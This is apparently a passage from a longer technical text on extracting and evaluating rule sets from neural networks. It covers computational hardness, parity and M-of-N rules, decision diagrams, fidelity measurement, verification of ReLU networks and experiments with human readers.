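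Access to the network doesn't remove the difficulty. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, reports a 1996 result by Golea that, in many cases, extracting rules from a trained network and extracting them directly from data are both NP-hard. Checking a finished rule set can also be hard. According to *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks*, deciding whether a rule set is consistent, or whether it covers every input, is co-NP-hard if premises can combine inequalities on weighted sums of inputs.

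These hardness results concern the worst case, and rules from a particular network may be much easier to shorten. With ten two-valued inputs there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible premises, because a premise can require each input to be on, require it to be off, or leave it out. Lehmann and colleagues counted the premises that guarantee the output but would lose that guarantee if any condition were removed. They found 584 on average for random functions of ten inputs, but only four for Monks 1, an artificial benchmark that also needs ten inputs in their coding. Those four rules described it completely. It can therefore still be worth trying to shorten a long list, but when simplification stops at 200 rules, we usually can't tell whether 200 is the minimum or the method missed a list of 20.

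### Functions with no short list

On the related benchmark Monks 2, the same method returned 104 rules. Each record has six attributes, and the answer is yes if exactly two of them have the value 1. Lehmann and colleagues attribute the large number of rules mainly to their coding, which uses two inputs for some attributes, so that "this attribute isn't 1" has to become two alternatives. If that could be written as a single condition, 15 rules would be enough, one for each pair of attributes, though even 15 rules with six conditions each are a clumsy way to express "exactly two".

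Parity is a more extreme case. The parity of n inputs is 1 if an odd number of them are on, so for two inputs it is exclusive-or. If a rule left out one input, switching that input would change the parity while the premise still held, so the rule would be wrong. Every rule must therefore mention all n inputs and can cover only one combination. Half of the 2ⁿ combinations have an odd number of inputs on, so an exact list needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ rules. For ten inputs, that is 512 rules with ten conditions each.

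The reductions that preserve every answer can't shrink the set of 512 rules, because the rules contain no contradictions and don't overlap. Dropping half of the rules makes the default answer wrong for 256 of the 1,024 combinations, which lowers fidelity to 75 per cent. Shorter, approximate rules are no better, because a rule that leaves out even one input is right for exactly half of the combinations it covers.

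Yet a small network can compute parity. For ten inputs, it needs ten hidden units. Unit h1 fires if at least one input is on, h2 if at least two are on, and so on up to h10. The output unit fires if h1 − h2 + h3 − h4 + … − h10 exceeds 0.5. If seven inputs are on, h1 to h7 fire and the sum is 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If six are on, the sum is 0. With two inputs and two hidden units, this is the first exclusive-or network.

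We can describe the ten-input network with 15 rules. Ten define the hidden units, each in the form "at least k of the ten inputs are on", and the other five define the output: h1 fires but h2 doesn't, h3 fires but h4 doesn't, and so on. Merging by substitution replaces this short description with a much longer one. The condition "h5 fires" becomes 252 alternatives, and so does "h6 doesn't fire". Combining them gives 63,504 conjunctions, all but 252 of them contradictory. Those 252 cover only the case where exactly five inputs are on. Even after a perfect clean-up, the full merge leaves 512 rules.

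In this network, merging removes hidden units that a reader could interpret and leaves a list of rules too long to follow, even though its purpose was to make up for units that can't be interpreted. The function is simple despite the long list, since "an odd number of inputs are on" describes it completely, but the list lacks the idea of counting. If a network's own units don't provide such an idea, the description has to introduce one.

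### Adding intermediate concepts

M-of-N rules add a simple form of counting: they test whether at least M of N conditions hold. For Monks 2, "at least two attributes are 1, but not at least three" replaces all 104 rules.

Some measures of complexity give no credit for the compactness of M-of-N rules. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* measures an M-of-N rule by the number of conditions in its DNF, which is M times the number of ways to choose M items from N. A 5-of-9 rule has a complexity of 5 × 126 = 630, the same as its 126 conjunctions written out in full. A method that minimises this measure will tend to avoid rules that a person could read at a glance.

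A named subconcept is a condition that has its own definition and can be used in other rules. For parity, we can define "odd so far" one input at a time. After two inputs, it holds if exactly one of them is on. After three, it holds if exactly one of "odd after two" and "the third input is on" is true, and later inputs work the same way. Each step takes two rules of two conditions each, so ten inputs need 18 rules and 36 conditions instead of 5,120 conditions. Because the rules follow one pattern, a reader who understands the first two steps can follow the rest.

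A new concept may also misrepresent how the network works. In the network above, the number of inputs that are on is h1 + h2 + … + h10, so its hidden layer does count them. Another network could split the inputs into pairs and begin by applying the hidden units of the second exclusive-or network to each pair. Those units have the same activations when both inputs are on as when neither is, so the total is lost after the first layer. "An odd number of inputs are on" would still exactly describe that network's answers, but it would be false to say that the network counts its inputs.

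Decision diagrams contain unnamed intermediate concepts. They are like decision trees, except that branches can rejoin when the rest of the decision is the same. A tree for ten-input parity must test every input on every path, so it has 1,024 leaves. A diagram needs only 19 tests, one for the first input and two for each of the others (one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far"). For the 5-of-9 unit from earlier, a diagram needs 25 tests, while an exact tree has 252 leaves.

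The order of the tests can greatly affect a diagram's size. Take the function "x1 and x2, or x3 and x4, or x5 and x6, or x7 and x8, or x9 and x10", which is already a readable list of five rules. A diagram that tests the inputs in that order has ten tests. One that tests all the odd-numbered inputs first has 62, because each combination of their values needs its own branch. It is also easier to trace one set of input values through a diagram than to understand the whole diagram, unless somebody works out what the points where its paths join represent.

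No efficient general method is likely to find the best intermediate concepts. A formula that nests "and", "or" and "not" can be far shorter than the shortest DNF, but researchers had long conjectured that finding the shortest such formula is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete, according to *The complexity of formula minimization* (Buchfuhrer, 2008). The research wiki entry *Minimum equivalent expression* credits the proof to a 2011 paper by Buchfuhrer. Useful concepts therefore often come from people who know the subject. For example, Towell and Shavlik's nine promoter rules depend on regions of DNA that biologists had already named.

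## Checking the description against the network and with readers

The usual check on a finished rule set is its fidelity to the network. Fidelity can be high even if the rules miss the behaviour someone wanted to understand.

### What a fidelity figure can hide

Suppose a network reads 1,000 medical scans and flags 50 of them as suspicious, while the rule set extracted from it never flags any.

| network's answer | scans | scans on which the rules agree | agreement |
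|---|---|---|---|
| not suspicious | 950 | 950 | 100% |
| suspicious | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| all scans | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |

These rules only give a default answer and don't explain what makes the network flag a scan. Listing the agreement separately for each answer shows this failure, as does averaging the two percentages, which gives 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin.

The breast tissue data from the ECLAIRE experiments, where one class is far more common than the other, come close to this. Rule sets from four extraction methods all had a fidelity of about 89 per cent. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also measured AUC, which is how often a rule set scores a random case of one class above a random case of the other. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The four rule sets ranged from 72.5 to 77.4 per cent, and ECLAIRE's scored highest. They take this as a sign that ECLAIRE's rules are more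 faithful, but AUC compares the rules with the true classes, not with the network's answers. Agreement with the network on each class would be better evidence.

Sampling also limits what a fidelity figure can show. If a rule set agrees with the network on all 1,000 of 1,000 random inputs, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 in a million decisions, because a perfect score would occur about one time in 20 at that rate. Even this limit applies only to inputs from the same source, so a test on scans from one hospital provides no guarantee for scans from a different machine. It therefore helps to add unusual combinations of inputs, cases near the rules' cut-offs, and cases that the network gets wrong. Rules with high overall fidelity can still miss most of the network's mistakes, as Towell and Shavlik's did.

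Agreement between the rules and the network doesn't show that the network relies on the inputs the rules mention. To test this, we can change one input at a time, even if that produces a case that never occurs in the data. In the 1995 *NeuroRule* example, where the network relied partly on commission as an indicator of salary, tidier rules that mention only salary would still agree with it on ordinary records. But if we add a commission to the record of a 45-year-old who earns 80,000 and receives none, leaving the salary unchanged, the network moves this person from Group A to Group B, while the tidier rules keep them in Group A.

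This test can't reveal the steps inside the network. The two hand-made exclusive-or networks give the same answers as each other when we switch their inputs between 0 and 1. To check any intermediate steps in a description, we have to change the corresponding units or features and see whether the answer changes as predicted. Researchers did this when they replaced "Texas" with "California".

### Proving that a rule has no exceptions

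Sometimes a proof can replace sampling. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, hidden units h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), and output h1 − 2h2. We want to know whether the rule "if x1 is at least 0.8 and x2 is at most 0.2, then the output is at least 0.8" always holds.

For every input that satisfies the premise, x1 + x2 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so h1 is active. The output is x1 + x2 if h2 is inactive and 2 − (x1 + x2) if h2 is active. Both are at least 0.8 in this range, so the rule holds. If the conclusion were "at least 0.9", the input (0.8, 0) would be a counterexample, because its output is 0.8.

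The same reasoning works for any ReLU network. Once we fix which units are active, the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and linear programming can quickly determine whether any input breaks the rule. But each additional hidden unit can double the number of cases to check, although many combinations of active units can't occur.

*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that this problem is co-NP-complete. A counterexample is easy to confirm once found, but no known method can quickly rule out counterexamples in every case. The result covers premises that compare single inputs with cut-offs, premises about weighted sums, and M-of-N premises. It also covers monotonicity rules, such as "a higher income never turns an approval into a refusal".

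The paper asks two further questions about whole rule sets, without reference to a particular network:

| question | complexity |
|---|---|
| Does this rule hold for this network? | co-NP-complete |
| Is the rule set consistent, meaning that some network could obey all of it? | co-NP-hard |
| Is the rule set exhaustive, meaning that it leaves at most one possible output for each input? | co-NP-hard |

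"Co-NP-hard" means the problem is at least as hard as the first one and may be harder. The last two results don't apply to sets made up only of monotonicity rules. A network that always gives the same output obeys every such rule, so these sets are always consistent and never exhaustive.

Rules that we have proved for the network must be consistent, because the network obeys them all. Checking consistency is useful for unproved rules, since an inconsistent set must contain an error. The check has to do more than look for overlapping premises, because rules that never apply to the same input can still be inconsistent. For example, no ReLU network can obey both "if x is at most 0, the output is 0" and "if x is above 0, the output is 1", because its output can't jump from 0 to 1 at x = 0.

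If a ReLU network's numerical output varies, no finite set of these if-then rules can be both consistent and exhaustive. Suppose the network outputs 2x. The rule "if x is between 1 and 2, the output is between 2 and 4" is true, but many other functions fit it too. Narrower ranges exclude more of these functions, but never all of them. Rules that only name a class can avoid this problem, as the rules for exclusive-or do.

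The paper says its author knows of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but in 1995 Thrun used validity-interval analysis to prove rules of this kind without checking every combination of active units.

Most methods described earlier produce rules that hold only for most inputs, so trying to prove one will usually produce a counterexample, which shows where to narrow the premise. Even a proved rule may apply to few inputs or none. For example, a rule with the premise "age is below 10 and above 90" is true of every network, whatever its conclusion, because no input satisfies the premise. A proved rule set therefore also needs a coverage figure, the share of inputs that satisfy at least one premise.

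### Extracting the rules again

Another check is to repeat the extraction and compare the results. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list a measure of this kind, which compares the predictions of rules extracted after different training sessions. (They call it consistency, which has nothing to do with the logical consistency above.)

Comparing the predictions of two rule sets is a weak test if both describe the same network. If each matches the network on 95 per cent of inputs, they must match each other on at least 90 per cent, even if they share no conditions. The rules' premises need comparing too, particularly if people will read them as an account of what the network's output depends on.

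The number of rules is a crude measure of stability, but large swings in it are a clear warning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues ran each method five times per task and published the mean number of rules and its standard deviation. Dividing the second by the first gives the relative spread:

| task | DeepRED (with C5.0) | REM-D | ECLAIRE | black-box C5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exclusive-or with ten inputs | 1.75 | 1.88 | 0.19 | 0 |
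| breast cancer, receptor type | 1.94 | 1.87 | 0.32 | 0.14 |
| breast cancer, tissue type | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| MAGIC | 1.91 | 1.87 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| MiniBooNE | 1.14 | 1.20 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| letters | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

For both older methods, the number of rules varied by more than its mean on four of the six tasks. DeepRED's figures on the receptor data, for example, are consistent with one run producing almost 20,000 rules and four producing a few hundred or fewer. The median would be a better summary. The black-box learner varied least on every task, but on exclusive-or only because it returned the same default answer each time.

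Each run trained on four fifths of the data, so any two runs shared three quarters of their training examples. Small changes in the data can therefore accompany very large changes in the rules. ECLAIRE's smaller spread supports Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues' view that merging causes this variation. But differences between the networks' hidden layers could also explain it, because multiplying rules would magnify those differences as well as differences between decision trees. A direct test would be to extract rules from one fixed network with different samples of data, then from several retrained networks with the same sample.

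Rules that change only when the network is retrained may still describe the network in use well. But if repeated extractions from the same network give different rules, some of their content comes from the extraction method, and only the conditions that keep recurring deserve much trust.

### Experiments with readers

A faithful and stable description is of little use if people can't work with it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) reviews earlier experiments on this, several of which compared formats. In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011), Huysmans and colleagues compared the three formats on credit scoring. People preferred decision tables, which list combinations of conditions in a grid with the answer for each, and were more accurate with them. A 1992 study of games found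 that people preferred trees to tables. In 2016, Lakkaraju and colleagues found that people described a classifier's boundaries faster and more accurately from unordered rules than from an ordered list. This is probably because a reader of an ordered list has to check that no earlier rule applies.

These comparisons don't show which properties of a rule set make it hard to use, so Lage and colleagues varied the properties one or two at a time. They wrote rules by hand about what imaginary aliens like to eat, or which medicines suit them, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one already given, or work out whether changing one fact would make a recommendation right or wrong. Lage and colleagues recruited 900 people online, 150 for each of six experiments. They analysed the answers of 367 and excluded the rest, mostly for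 failing the practice questions.

The table shows the estimated effect on the time people took to answer correctly. Each range covers the food and medicine versions.

| change to the rule set | effect on time per question |
|---|---|
| one more line | 1.0 to 1.2 seconds longer |
| one more term in each conclusion | 1.6 to 2.4 seconds longer |
| one more newly defined concept | 5.9 to 6.0 seconds longer |
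| writing the concepts out in full instead of naming them | 7.9 to 13 seconds shorter |
| repeating the input conditions more often | no clear effect |

(Lage and colleagues write that the effects of length were statistically significant only in the food version. Their own table of results shows stronger evidence in the medicine version, so they may have swapped the two.)

None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues suggest this is because they asked people to put accuracy before speed, so harder rules slowed people down rather than causing more mistakes. People were, however, slower and less accurate when they had to work out the effect of a change than when they had to predict a recommendation.

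Adding a new concept slowed readers about as much as adding five or six lines, although the two figures come from separate experiments. Readers were also quicker when a concept was written out in full than when they had to look up its name. This is some evidence against named subconcepts like those that shortened the description of parity, though each named concept in these experiments appeared only twice, so naming it saved little reading. Lage and colleagues also cite work by Schmid and colleagues in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes helped people apply rules faster. A new name is therefore most likely to be worthwhile if it replaces a lot of repetition or if readers already know the idea.

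The longest rule sets had ten lines, not counting any definitions, so we can't infer from the results how people would cope with 200 rules. Excluding three fifths of the participants also removed many who might have struggled most.

### Predicting a model and catching its mistakes

People may want a description of a model so they can notice when it is wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with a model's help. The model was a weighted sum rather than a rule set. It used either two or eight properties of an apartment, and participants saw either its weights or only its predictions. Every version made the same predictions for the apartments used to compare the groups, so any difference in behaviour came from how the model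 was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-property model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-property model. On average, everyone would have done better to follow the model than to adjust its predictions.

The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the weights corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result. In the third, people estimated all the prices before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, the difference returned among people who saw no warning, but it largely disappeared when people were warned about the unusual combination of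 rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment itself.

The researchers, however, had seen from the same weights that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they designed the test apartment accordingly. A readable model can therefore help someone who has time to look for its faults, even if it doesn't help someone making one decision after another.

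### Rules that people find convincing

People may also accept a description because it sounds right. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) distinguishes comprehensibility from plausibility. Comprehensibility is measured by how few mistakes people make when they apply a model to new cases, while plausibility is how willing they are to accept it as an explanation. The researchers collected nearly 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules in four subject areas. People showed no general preference for shorter rules, and in two of the areas they preferred longer ones.

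Fürnkranz and colleagues relate this to the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. An extra condition can make a rule sound more convincing, although it can only reduce the number of cases the rule covers.

They argue that a good model should be plausible as well as comprehensible. Plausibility is a reasonable requirement for a model people will use to make decisions, but it can mislead when the aim is to describe a network. A network may rely on something that makes no sense to an expert, and the correct description will sound wrong. If we choose between two descriptions by asking experts which is more convincing, we may discard the one that reveals the fault.

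### What the number of rules measures

According to El Mekkaoui and colleagues, comprehensibility is usually measured by size, meaning the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. The experiments support this only in part. Longer rule sets take longer to use, but a simple count gives a new concept the same weight as any other line and leaves out layout. In pilot tests, Lage and colleagues found that colours, the position of items on the screen, and whether the text was set out as rules or paragraphs all affected speed and accuracy.

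Size also matters less if a reader needs only part of the description. To classify one case with a decision tree, a reader follows only a single path. *What makes classification trees comprehensible* reports a survey in which 69 people answered 98 questions about decision trees. The results support measuring comprehensibility by the depth of the leaves and the number of branches on the paths to them, which a count of leaves does not capture.

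There may still be a useful upper limit on the size of an explanation. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using no more than 32 concepts to explain an image classifier, according to *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026). The largest group of participants wanted fewer than 16, and people were most accurate with at most eight. These figures are for lists of visual concepts, so they are only a rough guide for rule sets.

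For two rule sets in the same format, a count is a fair first comparison. To find out how well people understand the network, we have to give them the rules and ask them to predict its answers to new inputs. This tests the rules and the readers together, and the best result may not come from the most faithful rules. Suppose that there are two possible answers, and that readers' mistakes are unrelated to the rules' mistakes:

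| rule set | rules match the network | readers apply the rules correctly | readers predict the network correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| long | 95% | 85% | 81.5% |
| short | 90% | 97% | 87.6% |

The last column includes the few cases in which a reader misapplies a wrong rule and gets the right answer by luck. With these invented figures, people who read the less faithful rules would know more about what the network does. The automated scores for descriptions of single units can't replace this test, because they use a language model in place of a human reader, and a person may be unable to use a description that a language model can.
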